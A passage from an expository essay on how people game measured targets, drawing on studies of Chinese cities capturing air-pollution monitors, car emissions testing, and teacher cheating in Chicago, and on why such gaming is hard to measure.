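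In 2016 the central government handed nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself so they wouldn't depend on the cities they monitored. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities began paying them anyway by giving them other government contracts. The chance that a city had awarded such a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

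After a city signed a contract with its monitor, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform in those cities.

Fisman and colleagues found that environmental penalties for air pollution fell for firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with those 30 to 45 kilometres away. A city that was actually cleaning its air might also have bought equipment from its monitor, and satellites are too imprecise to detect every local improvement, but such a city would presumably have been at least as strict with polluters near its stations as with those farther away. The gaming therefore seems to have reduced real efforts to cut pollution as well as falsifying the score.

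Greenstone and colleagues had used the automatic readings to show that the old reports were unreliable. Within a few years, people had reason to game the automatic readings too, and Fisman and colleagues had to rely on satellite data. A second measurement may stay accurate only as long as no rewards depend on it.

### Long horizons and missing cases

Most experiments would have been too short to capture these responses. After controlling for model, season and other factors, Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap between laboratory and road was only about 5 percentage points larger for cars released in 2008 than for those released in 2006, but about 37 points larger for cars released in 2014. A two-year trial that began when the EU announced its policy would have missed most of the gaming. The Chinese officials' response also took years to develop, and it depended on effects on their careers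 that no researcher could impose.

Observation has a selection problem, though, because it misses gaming that succeeds completely. Jacob and Levitt rarely detected the cheating they simulated when it was modest, and Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious reports tended to fall on days when they were hardest to detect. These methods are therefore more likely to miss careful gaming than clumsy gaming.

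Scandals distort the picture in the other direction. Jacob and Levitt mention Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut whose answer sheets had up to five times as many erasures as those of other schools in its district. 89 per cent of these erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one. Investigators looked at Stratfield because the evidence was blatant, and the case does not show how many other schools cheated.

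The data from Europe, Chicago and China are better evidence than a collection of scandals because they cover followers in general, not only those who were caught. The Chinese data include cities with no sign of under-reporting, and the Chicago data cover most of the city's classes. But researchers chose which schemes to study and may have favored those where they already suspected gaming, so averaging these cases would not show how often rewarding a score leads to gaming.

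Random checks would help to measure cheating, at least within a single scheme. Chicago's retest included 24 randomly chosen classes, each retested on one test. If 2 per cent of classes cheat on any given test, a random group of 24 would contain about 0.5 cheating classes on average. For a reliable measure, the city would have had to retest several hundred classes, nearly all of them honest.
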